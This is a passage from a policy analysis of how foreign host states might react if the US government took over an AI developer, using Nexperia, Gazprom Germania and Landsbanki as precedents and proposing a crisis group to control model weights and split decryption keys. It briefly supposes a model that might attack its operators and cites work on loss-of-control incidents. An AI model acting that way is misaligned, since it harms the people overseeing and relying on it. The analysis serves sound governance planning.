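The EU leaves these decisions to its member states. Under a 2019 regulation, the European Commission can give an opinion on a foreign investment but cannot block it. The regulation defines a foreign investor as a person or undertaking from outside the EU, a definition that fits awkwardly when a government seizes a company by statute. Ireland's screening law, in force since January 2025, covers changes of control of businesses in Ireland that work on critical technologies, including AI. In December 2025, EU negotiators agreed on a new regulation that would make every member state screen investments in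 sensitive technologies after an 18-month transition, though each state would still make the final decision.

Host governments can also let a foreign owner keep its shares but change the rights attached to them. Milhaupt and colleagues argue that governments are moving from approving or blocking deals to restructuring companies long after the investment. When Italy stripped Sinochem of its governance rights in Pirelli, control effectively passed to an Italian shareholder who had recently been the company's chief executive. Britain could accept American ownership of Tamarack on condition that a British board controlled London's half of the key.

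### The EU AI Act

The European Commission has stronger powers over AI models than over investments. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. Under Article 93, it can request that a developer comply with the Act, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

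The Commission would need a reason connected with the model. For example, its own evaluation might give it serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the kind of large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause. A change of owner does not breach the Act, but the American government could give the Commission grounds to act by removing the model's safeguards or no longer answering the Commission's questions.

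The Commission can demand access to a model, including its source code, to evaluate it, but it cannot take over the developer or keep the model. A withdrawal would deprive Tamarack of customers in 27 countries, but it would have little effect on a government that had already decided to reserve the model for its army, because the Act does not cover AI systems used exclusively for military purposes. Evaluation and dialogue with the developer also take time, so Article 93 is better suited to a dispute lasting months than to the first days of a takeover.

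### Nexperia

The fight over Nexperia is the closest recent example of a host state intervening in a technology company. Nexperia makes simple chips for cars, phones and other products. Its Chinese parent, Wingtech, owns it through Yuching Holding. Nexperia produces silicon wafers mainly in Germany and Britain, then ships them to China, Malaysia and the Philippines, where workers cut, package and test the chips. Before the dispute, about 70 percent of its shipments came from a plant in Dongguan, in southern China, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*.

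#### The order and the court

On 30 September 2025, the Dutch economic affairs minister, Vincent Karremans, used the Goods Availability Act against Nexperia. The government had last invoked that law in 1952, according to its *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025). The Dutch investment screening law could not be used because it applies retroactively only to purchases from September 2020 onward, and Wingtech had taken control of Nexperia before then.

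Karremans told parliament that Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, was improperly moving production equipment, money and technology to a foreign company that Zhang controlled. He said in his letter that Nexperia's European production would soon have disappeared without the order (Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs, *Bedrijfslevenbeleid*, 2025). The order let him block decisions that threatened production or know-how, but ordinary production was to continue. He denied having taken control of Nexperia and described the state's role as supervision. Nexperia and its 30 entities worldwide were not to change their assets, intellectual property, business or staff for a year, according to Yicai Global's *Wingtech Hasn’t Fully Regained Control of Nexperia Despite Dutch Gov’t Lifting Order*. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) notes that the Goods Availability Act does not spell out the power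 to block or reverse company decisions, which appears to give the minister considerable discretion.

The court's measures had more effect on control. On 1 October, some of Nexperia's executives asked the Enterprise Chamber, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's division for company disputes, to investigate the company. The judges suspended Zhang, appointed a director with a deciding vote, and transferred all but one of Nexperia's shares to an administrator. The court insists in *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia* that this was not expropriation. Yuching still owns the shares but has lost its voting majority while the case continues.

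The Dutch government says the court case was entirely separate from its order, though it joined the case to explain the public interest. The Dutch were also under pressure from the US, whose officials had warned them in June 2025 that Nexperia might lose access to the American market if Zhang stayed, according to DutchNews.nl's *US officials had warned about “problematic” Nexperia in June* (2025).

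#### China's answer

On 4 October, China began requiring a license for exports from Nexperia's Chinese sites. Customers ran short of chips, and some stopped production. Honda temporarily closed factories in China and Japan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nexperia China claims to be making chips using 12-inch wafers*. Nexperia then stopped sending wafers to its Chinese plants, accusing them of not paying.

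China was the home state of the whole group, but it also hosted Nexperia's factories in Dongguan and elsewhere, so it could use a host state's powers against the Dutch company. The Chinese subsidiaries stopped following instructions from the Dutch head office and found other wafer suppliers. They claimed to have delivered more than 11 billion chips to over 800 customers since mid-October 2025.

On 1 November, the United States and China announced an agreement to resume the chip exports. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November, seven weeks after issuing it, although Nexperia still has to tell him if it moves production equipment or know-how between its sites. In the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, a Volt member accepted that the government had needed to intervene but called the intervention messy. The company remained divided, but the shortage eased, and CMS's *Europe's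 chip crisis* (2026) reported in March that car makers had found solutions.

#### Two courts again

On 11 February 2026, the Enterprise Chamber ordered a full investigation and kept its measures in place. It found indications that Zhang had changed the company's strategy without consulting colleagues and had restricted the powers of European managers. This gives Karremans's account some support, but the court has not yet ruled on whether there was mismanagement.

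Wingtech sued Nexperia in Dongguan for 8 billion yuan, about $1.2 billion. In August, the Dongguan court froze Nexperia's stakes in five Chinese subsidiaries until August 2029, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets*. In early November, it barred the sale of Nexperia shares and specified intellectual property. Nexperia said it had begun a $2 billion claim in Amsterdam against Wingtech, Zhang and two Chinese subsidiaries, which it accused of building a separate supply chain (Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit*).

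Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that the Enterprise Chamber responded on 11 November by ordering Wingtech to withdraw two of its Chinese claims, including a demand for all of Nexperia's shares free of charge. Wingtech faces penalties of up to €300 million if it disobeys. The court also allowed its appointed officials to look for investors. According to Wingtech, the officials had proposed that it keep the Chinese companies while outside investors took control of the rest. The officials deny that they are preparing to divide Nexperia or sell a majority stake.

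According to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute*, Wingtech says it will appeal and that the Dutch ruling has no effect in China. The company also warns that anyone who helps violate the Chinese orders may be liable under Chinese law. A manager who obeys one court may therefore face penalties from the other.

By December 2026, the Netherlands had kept Nexperia's European plants and technology out of Zhang's control, but Nexperia had lost its most important factories. It wrote off $1.18 billion for 2025, against revenue of $2.04 billion, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026). Wingtech's revenue fell by more than 90 percent in the first half of 2026, and its auditor could not verify 57 percent of its assets, mostly because Wingtech had no access to the Nexperia companies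 that held them.

An AI developer could split in the same way, but the two halves would depend on each other less evenly. Nexperia's Chinese plants needed a steady supply of wafers and took months to replace it. A subsidiary with a complete copy of the weights, the key and enough chips could keep running the model without further deliveries from its parent. Tamarack's Norwegian and Emirati sites have the weights and enough chips but not the key.

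### Gazprom Germania

In 2022, Gazprom Germania, the German subsidiary of Russia's state gas company, owned gas storage sites and trading businesses in several countries. At the end of March, five weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, Gazprom announced that it was giving up the subsidiary. An obscure Russian firm appeared as the new owner and ordered the subsidiary's liquidation. On 4 April, Germany's economy ministry used foreign trade law to give the shareholder's voting rights to the German energy regulator as trustee. The ministry argued that the new owner had not obtained the approval it needed to buy critical infrastructure.

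Germany gained control of a working company within a day. The regulator could replace the managers and stop the liquidation, and it also controlled Gazprom Germania's foreign subsidiaries, including a large gas trading company in London. This was the share route, except that a host state used it, starting with a company in the middle of the group. Britain had no reason to object, because it also wanted the gas to keep flowing.

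Russia could not take Gazprom Germania back, so in May it banned Russian firms from dealing with the company and most of its subsidiaries. The company then had to buy replacement gas at crisis prices. Germany lent it billions of euros and renamed it Securing Energy for Europe. In November, Germany nationalized the company, replacing a trusteeship it had first announced for six months with permanent ownership.

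### Landsbanki

Britain's dispute with Iceland in 2008 concerned money more than operations. The Icelandic bank Landsbanki took deposits from about 300,000 customers in Britain through a branch that traded as Icesave. When Landsbanki failed that October, Iceland moved domestic deposits to a new bank and left the foreign branches' deposits in the failed one. On 8 October, the British Treasury froze Landsbanki's assets in Britain under the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001, which also lets the Treasury freeze assets when somebody is likely to harm the British economy.

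The freeze, which lasted until June 2009, kept the assets in Britain while the government repaid Icesave's retail depositors in full. Icelanders were furious because they felt they had been treated like terrorists, and in 2010 and 2011 they voted down two agreements to reimburse Britain and the Netherlands. In 2013, the court that hears such disputes for Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway ruled that Iceland had not broken its deposit guarantee obligations.

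Britain got its money back from Landsbanki's estate by early 2016. The freeze was probably only part of the reason, because Iceland had also given depositors priority over other creditors.

All three host governments acted within days, using laws written for other purposes. Each gained control of what was on its own territory, and Germany also gained control of a good deal outside it. China and Russia responded by withholding something the company involved needed. The only comparable thing Iceland could withhold was repayment. If the American government lost an AI data center abroad, it could withhold chips, software updates and its half of the key.

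### When a foreign state owns the developer

A host state that seizes a private developer's property mainly faces lawsuits from the owners. Once a foreign government owns the developer, the property may also come under state immunity, the rule that courts generally do not judge foreign states or seize their property.

Immunity can even help a state keep property it could not have won in court. In 1937, during the Spanish Civil War, the Republican government requisitioned ships registered in Bilbao. One of them, the *Cristina*, was in Cardiff, where the Spanish consul went aboard, dismissed the captain and took possession. The owners sued to get the ship back. Under the territorial rule, a Spanish decree should not have transferred property in Wales, but the House of Lords stopped the case in 1938 because hearing it would have meant bringing a foreign state before the court.

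The State Immunity Act 1978 has since narrowed this protection in Britain. A claimant can sue a foreign state over commercial transactions and, after winning, seize property that the state uses for commercial purposes. The property's current use matters more than its history. In *SerVaas v Rafidain Bank* (2012), the UK Supreme Court protected claims that Iraq had bought against a failed bank. The debts arose from commerce, but Iraq meant to send the proceeds to a public development fund. By the same reasoning, weights in use by the American army would be better protected than weights serving paying customers.

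The way a government takes over the developer also affects immunity. Taking the shares works better for title, but Tamarack remains a separate company, which normally has no immunity in a commercial dispute merely because a state owns it. Taking the weights directly lets the government claim immunity for them as state property, but a Norwegian court may not accept that the government owns the Norwegian copy.

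Immunity restrains courts more clearly than it restrains governments, because lawyers disagree about how far it prevents a government from freezing foreign state property by executive order. Britain's Landsbanki order also covered money related to the bank that the Icelandic government and central bank held, and EU governments have kept Russian central bank reserves frozen since 2022. The American government would be better protected if it kept a disk with the London half of the key in its embassy, which British police may not enter without permission.

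A home state could also negotiate protection in advance. A&O Shearman's *Geopolitics, AI, and data center development* describes "data embassies" in Luxembourg and Saudi Arabia, which are cloud facilities under another nation's jurisdiction. Such an agreement could cover a developer's weights, though the host would still control the roads and electricity serving the facility.

#### Customers and landlords

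Immunity does not oblige anyone to keep doing business with the new owner. Customers, cloud companies and landlords may have contracts that they can end after a change of control. An ordinary English lease continues when the tenant company's shares change hands, unless the lease provides otherwise. If the government takes the company's assets rather than its shares, it may need the landlord's consent to take over the lease.

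European customers could also switch suppliers. The EU's Data Act lets customers of cloud services do so with at most two months' notice, and this would probably cover many companies that use a model over the internet. Some customers already worry about American orders to their suppliers. A&O Shearman reports that Microsoft has given its European operations a board made up entirely of European nationals and promised to contest in court any order to suspend them. A company owned by the American government would struggle to make that promise credible.

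### What the four hosts could do to Tamarack

Suppose Tamarack's model is running in Texas, Norway and the UAE when the American government nationalizes the parent company. Britain could call in the takeover and forbid the London staff to supply their half of the key, perhaps on the same day. The model would then stop working in all three countries as the machines restarted, unless somebody in London had already copied that half to San Francisco. Britain could not take control of the model itself, because it has neither the weights nor the other half of the key.

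Ireland could open a screening review, and an Irish court could freeze the Dublin company's accounts if a creditor showed that the money was likely to disappear. Either step could stop sales in Europe and put pressure on the new owner, but neither would disable the model or help Ireland run it.

Norway's Security Act lets the government stop activities that pose more than an insignificant risk to national security. In 2021, the government used the act to block a Russian-controlled company from buying Bergen Engines, a Norwegian manufacturer. That decision took weeks, but the government could move faster in an emergency. It could probably order the data center to cut its outside connections and ignore instructions from the American parent company. If the order arrived before San Francisco's shutdown command, the model would stay in memory.

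If Norwegian police cut the electricity to secure the site, they would disable the model and be left with encrypted files. Even with Britain's help, they would have only half of the key. To capture the model, they would have to keep the machines running and copy the weights out of memory. This is technically difficult, and the cloud company's engineers might refuse to do it.

The UAE could act fastest because its government controls the company that owns the machines. The government could call the managers and have them cut the outside connection within the hour, without a court order or a new law. Emirati engineers could then keep using the model and try to extract the weights until the last machine restarted.

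## When foreign governments would have reason to cooperate

The Emirati government could keep Tamarack's model running against American wishes, but it might prefer to help switch the model off. Where the law leaves a host government a choice, its answer will depend largely on what it expects to gain or lose. Bank regulators have an argument for why a host should usually help:

1. Host states lose if the group breaks apart.
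2. The home state's takeover preserves what the hosts need from the group.
3. The hosts can trust the home state to treat them as well as it treats its own people.
4. Host states should therefore cooperate with the takeover.

The unused plan for resolving Credit Suisse came close to satisfying all three premises, and the host authorities were ready to support it.

### The territorialist's reply

A territorialist can agree that a breakup destroys value but deny that every host loses by it. Many countries share the loss, while a host that holds on to local assets keeps the whole benefit for its own claimants. A host that expects others to do the same is worse off if it waits. Every host may therefore have a reason to ring-fence, even though all of them would do better by cooperating. The temptation is stronger with AI because model weights, unlike a bank's cash, can be copied. A host with the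 weights, the key and enough chips could keep a working model while the rest of the group collapsed.

A home authority answers to its own parliament and taxpayers, so even when acting in good faith it will first save what its own country needs. Iceland put its domestic depositors first in 2008. An AI developer has limited computing power, and after a takeover the home government would decide who gets it in a shortage.

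The territorialist's best point is that a host has to give up its assets now and trust the home state to treat it fairly later, and no court can make the home state keep its word. Bankers answer that Switzerland, Britain and the United States all host each other's banks, so a government that breaks its word may later need the others' help. This is a good answer for banks but a weak one for AI, because the leading developers are concentrated in the United States and China. A country without a large developer of its own cannot retaliate in kind and would have to use something else, such as access to its market or its data centers.

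### What governments said about the June directive

The American directive of June 2026 led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide. It did not need foreign cooperation, but it produced the best evidence so far of how friendly governments react when the United States restricts a model they use.

The European Commission responded two days later. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, accepted that the new models raised serious cybersecurity concerns but said emergency measures should not discriminate against partners (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). The next day, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said that Europe was not a security risk to the United States and urged quick adoption of a package of laws to reduce dependence on foreign technology (The Star, 2026, *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security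 risk'*). One proposal would favor European companies in the most sensitive public contracts for cloud computing and AI.

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, was milder. He said that nobody had done anything wrong, but that countries would be wrong not to diversify (Los Angeles Times, *Canada's Mark Carney says U.S. AI restrictions underscore risks of dependence* (2026)). Carney, who chaired the Financial Stability Board for seven years after the 2008 crisis, said that dependence on a few AI models created a risk like the one that connected banks had created, and that the remedy was "redundancy and diversity". He also said that Canadian and American officials were still exchanging information well (Erkul Dayanc, *Canadian premier warns AI export ban shows risks of reliance* (2026)).

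At the G7 summit that week, French president Emmanuel Macron welcomed American recognition that advanced models could be dangerous, but called the response "strictly nationalist" (Broadband Breakfast's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026)). He promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, said democracies needed unrestricted access to advanced models to protect their critical infrastructure, according to Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème*. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, praised American efforts to make developers act responsibly and argued that European access was in both sides' interest. The leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give approved countries or companies access to American models (Japan Today's *At G7, Macron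 says he expects progress on broadening access*), but had not agreed on it when the summit ended.

Governments also lobbied in private. Virkkunen confirmed that she had raised the ban with the Trump administration, according to PYMNTS's *EU and White House Met on Anthropic Access Following Ban*. An unnamed Indian official told Das and Aryan (2026) that India would seek access through diplomatic channels (*US govt's curbs on Anthropic models reignite calls for sovereign AI*). Britain reportedly asked for an exemption. The often-repeated claim that it had "zero chance" of getting one comes from one anonymous source in the Telegraph, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*.

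These governments mostly did not dispute that Washington could restrict a dangerous model. They objected to being denied access for being foreign. This suggests that they would accept a halt more readily if it also applied to Americans, although they may have been polite because they wanted the models back. All of them were on good terms with the United States, so their statements are weak evidence of what China would do.

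### The case for sovereign AI

Politicians outside government and outside experts went further. *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (Shamir, 2026) reports that Gabriel Attal, a French presidential candidate, and the Dutch politician Geert Wilders were among those calling for AI sovereignty. They meant that a country should be able to rely on AI that no foreign government can switch off. Deccan Herald's *Autonomy Imperative* compares the directive to the technology restrictions that followed India's 1974 nuclear test, and argues that such restrictions eventually pushed India to build its own technology.

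European researchers quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* disagreed about the remedy. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich wanted joint European investment on the scale of Airbus, the aircraft maker that several European countries built together. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not compete with models like Mythos and should instead secure access through contracts tied to investment in data centers and backed by credible trade threats. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen said Europe lacks the large data centers and electricity that its own frontier models would need.

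Buying a "sovereign" system may not solve the problem either, because a national data center that uses American chips would still need American replacements. In *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026) observe that foreign companies now sell data centers, cloud services and language models under that label. They compare the buyers to Middle Eastern states in the twentieth century, which had oil but depended on American and British companies to produce it.

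The debate over sovereign AI matters for takeovers because a host country with a good alternative model would lose much less by refusing to help. A country that depends on one American developer would suffer badly if the group broke up, but it has little power to bargain over the terms of its cooperation. If sovereign AI succeeds, the home state will therefore have to offer more for cooperation.

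### Four reasons for a takeover

The three premises hold up differently depending on why the home state is taking over.

If the American government wants to halt a dangerous system, host countries that cooperate would gain protection from a danger that may be as serious for them as for the United States. But they would lose the service, and might also lose a defensive tool. Before the June directive, about 150 organizations in more than fifteen countries could use Mythos 5 to look for flaws in systems such as power and water networks, according to Clubic. Stopping every copy of the model matters more than keeping the group together, because one data center that keeps running it can defeat the purpose of the halt.

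A host would have little reason to keep a model that might attack its operators. But if the danger came from criminals misusing the model, a host might think its own engineers could use it safely, and would be tempted to keep its copy after everyone else had given theirs up. An ally would probably cooperate if it could repeat the tests and see that American agencies had also stopped using the model. A rival would be more suspicious of the tests, but would still have a reason to help if it thought the model threatened its own networks.

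A takeover to keep an insolvent developer's services running most resembles bank resolution, so the banking argument is strongest here. Hospitals and businesses in the host state keep a service they rely on, and local staff and suppliers get paid. But local creditors may have to wait, and the host government may have to contribute money. Customers can also switch AI suppliers more easily than depositors can recover money from a failed bank. The territorialist could argue that the host would do better to let customers switch and to rent the local data center to someone else. An ally with many customers would probably help anyway, but a rival might have few customers and care mainly about what the developer owed the rival's own companies.

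If the home state wants a military or economic advantage, it may intend to keep the model from the countries whose help it needs. The host could lose the service, and its data center could become a military target. A rival would refuse to help and would try to keep any copy within its reach. An ally might still accept these terms in a war that both countries were fighting, as England accepted Norway's shipping claims in 1942, but it would want a written agreement on its share of the benefits. In peacetime, if the aim was to help American companies, the ally's own companies would be competing with them, and the ally might respond much more like a rival.

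A takeover that punishes a company for a political dispute offers the host little except the home government's goodwill. Helping could damage the host's reputation as a safe place for foreign property, while refusing might attract the developer's staff and investors. An ally would probably avoid an open quarrel and leave the refusal to its courts, as the Netherlands did over Yukos, whereas a rival could refuse publicly. But breaking up the company might hurt customers in the host country, so the host could let the new managers keep the service running without accepting that the home state owned the company.

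| Purpose | Host gains | Host loses | Evidence it would want | Ally's likely answer | Rival's likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt a dangerous system | Protection from the danger | The service, including defensive uses | Tests it can repeat; proof that the home state has stopped too | Yes, if the halt applies to everyone | Perhaps, if the danger reaches it |
| Keep an insolvent developer running | Continued service; payment for staff and suppliers | Some priority for local creditors; perhaps public money | Cash forecasts; a plan for service and creditors in each country | Yes | Depends on its customers and claims |
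| Gain a military or economic advantage | A share of the benefits, if promised | The service; safety of local sites | A binding agreement on access and use | Perhaps for shared defense; probably no for commerce | No |
| Punish a company | Goodwill | The service; its reputation with investors | Equal treatment of similar companies; review by an independent court | Delay or quiet refusal | No |

These answers assume that the host state knows the purpose of the takeover. But a home state has a strong reason to describe any takeover as a safety measure, because that description is the most likely to win help from allies and rivals alike.

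### Mixed motives

The June directive shows how hard it can be to tell what a government's motive is. Presidential adviser David Sacks said the controls were meant to make Anthropic fix a flaw in Fable 5's safeguards, and a Pentagon official supported the action (ANI's *US Export Controls on Anthropic AI* (2026)). Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. Fortune (2026) suggested that the real target may have been the company, which Trump had called "out-of-control" and "Radical Left".

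Prospect's *Trump's Anthropic spat has made the case for AI sovereignty* (2026) connects the directive to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Defense secretary Pete Hegseth had named Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label the government usually reserves for Chinese companies such as Huawei. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, likewise presents Anthropic as a public example of what Washington can do to a developer. These are inferences from the sequence of events, and no American official has confirmed them.

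The facts fit both accounts. Amazon researchers had found a real weakness, and the government lifted the controls after Anthropic trained a filter against it. But Trump also said that he no longer saw the company as a security threat after meeting its chief executive at the G7, and that meeting had no obvious connection to the filter. The order also did not match the danger very well, because it barred foreigners but not Americans, who could have exploited the same weakness. This mismatch may reflect the available law more than the motive, since the Commerce Department was using its power over exports. A government can also be both worried about a model and pleased to have leverage over its developer.

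A foreign government could not easily check the official reason. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of the flaw, according to Verdict's *Anthropic suspends Fable 5, Mythos 5 access for foreign nationals*. In August, five Democratic senators were still asking the administration how it judged a model's risk to national security (Senator Mark Warner's office, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that volatile American policy undermines safety and governance worldwide. Such volatility also makes later safety claims less believable, including true ones.

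A host government can decide whether to cooperate without knowing the president's motives. It can ask whether the danger is real, whether the action fits the danger, and what the home state will do with the model afterwards.

### Making a safety claim believable

**Shared test results** would help most in judging whether the danger is real. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, examined Fable 5 before its release, so Britain had some evidence of its own in June. But AISI depends on developers for access. Anthropic reportedly did not let it test Mythos 5.1 before the model's September launch, although American bodies had access (ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). The EU's cybersecurity agency began testing the older Mythos 5 after months of talks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic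 skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Even with full access, experts may disagree about how to interpret a test, as Sacks and Anthropic did. Sharing the details of a flaw also gives more people a chance to exploit it.

Outside inspectors could check whether the home state had really stopped a model or was using it for something else. At the G7, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed an international forum that would set testing standards and provide impartial analysis. RUSI points out that there is no agreement on how much access outside evaluators need, and that developers are reluctant to give regulators that access. A home state would have even more to hide if its army used the model. A rival state might believe only its own inspectors, who could learn how to build a similar model.

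Hosts would see a time limit as a sign that the home state did not intend to keep the company. The June controls had no announced end date, though they lasted only 18 days. But governments can extend deadlines, and Germany turned its six-month trusteeship over Gazprom Germania into permanent ownership. Returning the company would also not restore its exclusive control of the weights if the home state had kept a copy, and the home state could gain a great deal from even a few months of exclusive use.

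A host can check a promise of continued service more easily than any other, because customers there would notice if the service stopped. Macron argued that the United States had a commercial reason to keep such a promise, since nobody would buy American AI that Washington might cut off at any moment. That reason would weaken if the government had taken over the developer for its army and no longer cared about sales. If the model really is too dangerous to run, the home state could at most offer a safer one, as Anthropic did in June by leaving its older models available.

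Röttger's idea of tying access to data centers would give the host something to withhold if the service stopped. Brookings suggests studying technical, contractual and diplomatic ways for the United States to reduce that kind of leverage. In Tamarack's case, Britain could protect itself more simply by having the London staff supply their half of the key each time a machine loads the model, without giving the Americans a copy to keep. If the American government broke its promises, Britain could withhold that half, though this would achieve little if the Americans had already obtained a copy of it or of the decrypted weights.

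## A crisis management group for an AI developer

Britain might want to keep its half of Tamarack's key, and Norway might want to repeat the safety tests, but nobody would have time to negotiate such terms in the first hours of a takeover. A bank's crisis management group (CMG) works on questions like these while the bank is still healthy. No government or research institute appears to have published a design for a CMG devoted to one AI developer. The design below is therefore original. It considers the banking arrangements one at a time and keeps those that fit.

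The closest proposals concern AI crises in general. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) want governments to draft agreements in advance, give AI institutes formal duties in a crisis, and prepare ways to shut models down. As a precedent, they cite an American-led draft on cutting the use of certain refrigerant gases, which was ready years before other states agreed to it in 2016. IDAIS, a series of meetings between scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere, produced the *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, which calls for national AI safety authorities to agree on incident reporting and contingency plans. A CMG would apply such ideas to one company's weights, keys, contracts and staff.

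### Who would belong

Some members of a bank's group have an obvious counterpart for an AI developer, and others have none.

| Member of a bank's group | What it contributes | Nearest counterpart for an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | Knowledge of the bank's condition | A government AI institute, or the EU AI Office |
| Resolution authority | Power to take over the bank | None yet |
| Central bank | Emergency cash | None; the finance ministry could lend money for computing and electricity |
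| Finance ministry | Public money | The finance ministry |
| Deposit insurer | Protection for depositors | None; customers mostly need a substitute service |

The missing resolution authority is the most serious gap. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas 2026) compares the American agencies that could oversee a private rule-making body for AI developers. The Securities and Exchange Commission has experience with such bodies but lacks the expertise and security clearances to test models for cyber or biological threats. A new agency could take years to set up. Thomas would build on CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center. According to Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, CAISI's annual budget is only $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for Britain's AISI. A takeover would demand more than the regulation Thomas discusses. Until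 Congress gives some agency the power to take control of a developer, the American member of a CMG could discuss a plan but might be unable to carry it out.

The central bank matters less. An insolvent developer needs somebody to pay for its computing, but one that has to switch off a model needs little emergency money.

A host state belongs in a bank's crisis management group if the local business matters for the bank's resolution. For an AI developer, the test should be whether something in the state's territory could keep the model running or prevent others from running it. The UAE and Norway would qualify because they have machines and complete copies of Tamarack's weights, and Britain would because it has half of the key. A state with a data center that holds the weights should therefore have a seat even if the developer employs nobody there.

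Ireland, where the developer has only customers and bank accounts, could have a separate arrangement with the American authority instead of joining the group. Host states outside the crisis management groups of at least five global banks have such arrangements. Developers move their weights more often than banks move their subsidiaries, so the group's membership would change frequently. The Financial Stability Board found that bank groups could generally bring in new members before they had finished amending their cooperation agreements.

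#### Secrets

A document that listed every copy of the weights and everyone with part of the key would be valuable to a thief or a foreign intelligence agency. American law also restricts who may see it. Thomas argues that foreign companies could not join an American rule-making body, partly because foreign nationals cannot get security clearances for the sensitive tests. Foreign officials would face similar restrictions unless their governments had an agreement on sharing classified material.

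The group could divide the plan so that Norway sees only the instructions for the Norwegian site, and only the home authority and Tamarack have the complete list. This would limit the damage from a leak, but no host could check whether the Americans had left a copy off the list. For test results, the group could follow Canada's AI safety institute, which favors openness about a test's purpose and method while withholding details that would help an attacker, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

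#### Rivals

China would not get a seat in the group for an American developer, nor would the United States get one for a Chinese developer. Wilkinson and colleagues say that China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights. However, a CMG mainly needs the states that hold a copy of the weights or part of the key, and an American developer has little reason to store either in China. If someone stole the weights and ran them in China, the group could do very little, and Washington would have to ask Beijing for help through another channel.

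### What the members would promise

Members first have to agree on what counts as an emergency. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) sets the threshold for an AI catastrophe at dozens of deaths or billions of dollars of damage, which it notes is consistent with definitions in Californian law and China's disaster relief plan. A CMG that waited for losses on that scale would act too late, so it should also respond to warning signs, such as a model running where its developer did not put it.

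**Notice before action.** A bank's home authority should consult the hosts before it acts. This rule can also work for an insolvent developer, whose problems may build up over months. It is risky for a dangerous model, because a few hours' warning is enough for someone to copy the weights, hide part of the key or disconnect a data center. In an emergency, the home authority should therefore notify the hosts when it acts and consult them afterwards. Because the hosts would give up prior consultation, any emergency suspension should expire after 72 hours in each host state unless that state renews it. The home authority should also give the hosts its evidence within 12 hours.

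To suspend the model, the American authority could have Tamarack's engineers send a shutdown command to every site, and the hosts would promise not to obstruct it for 72 hours. Each host could also order the model suspended on its own territory. Nobody could restart it without telling the others.

Custody of the key is harder to settle because the best arrangement depends on the purpose of the takeover. Requiring both halves lets either country prevent a restart, which is useful if the purpose is to halt the model. But if one half is lost, nobody can load the stored copies, which would be a disaster for an insolvent developer with hospitals among its customers. Cryptographers can split a key into three parts so that any two are enough. If Norway held the third part, the service could survive the loss of London's part, but San Francisco and Norway could load the model against Britain's wishes.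 For Tamarack, the group could keep the two halves and store a sealed backup of each in the same country as the original.

**Continued service.** A bank resolution authority can require other companies in the group to keep supplying essential services. Because the dangerous model itself should not stay in service, the agreement could name an older model as a substitute and list the hospitals, power companies and other customers that would get it first. If computing power ran short, each country could receive a share based on its use over the previous year. This formula would be crude, but officials could apply it quickly, even outside working hours.

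Employees also need to know what will happen to them, so the home state should guarantee their pay for several months and promise not to make them work on anything except the halt and the substitute service. The Financial Stability Board's standard protects resolution officials from liability for acting in good faith, including when they support a foreign proceeding. An engineer in London who helps shut down a model at an American official's request should have the same protection.

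In a dispute, the home state and the objecting host could each choose one technical expert, and those two could choose a third. The three would have 48 hours to report on whether the danger was real. Their report would not bind anyone, but every member of the crisis management group would have to leave the weights and keys where they were until it arrived.

#### Would anyone keep these promises?

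Informal cooperation can easily stop. The American government recently asked OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers not to give AISI new models before release, so Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. The Telegraph reported on 11 October 2026 that the government had reversed this decision. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* adds that the reversal followed lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan.

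The American government withdrew this access from one of its closest allies without any emergency forcing it to, so a non-binding agreement might fail even sooner under real pressure. The two governments repaired the damage within weeks because a British minister knew whom to call, but a takeover would leave only hours to do so. A CMG should therefore depend on promises as little as possible. For example, Britain would still have its half of the key in London if the American government broke its word, and a statute would still bind a Norwegian data center after a change of ministers.

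### The law behind the promises

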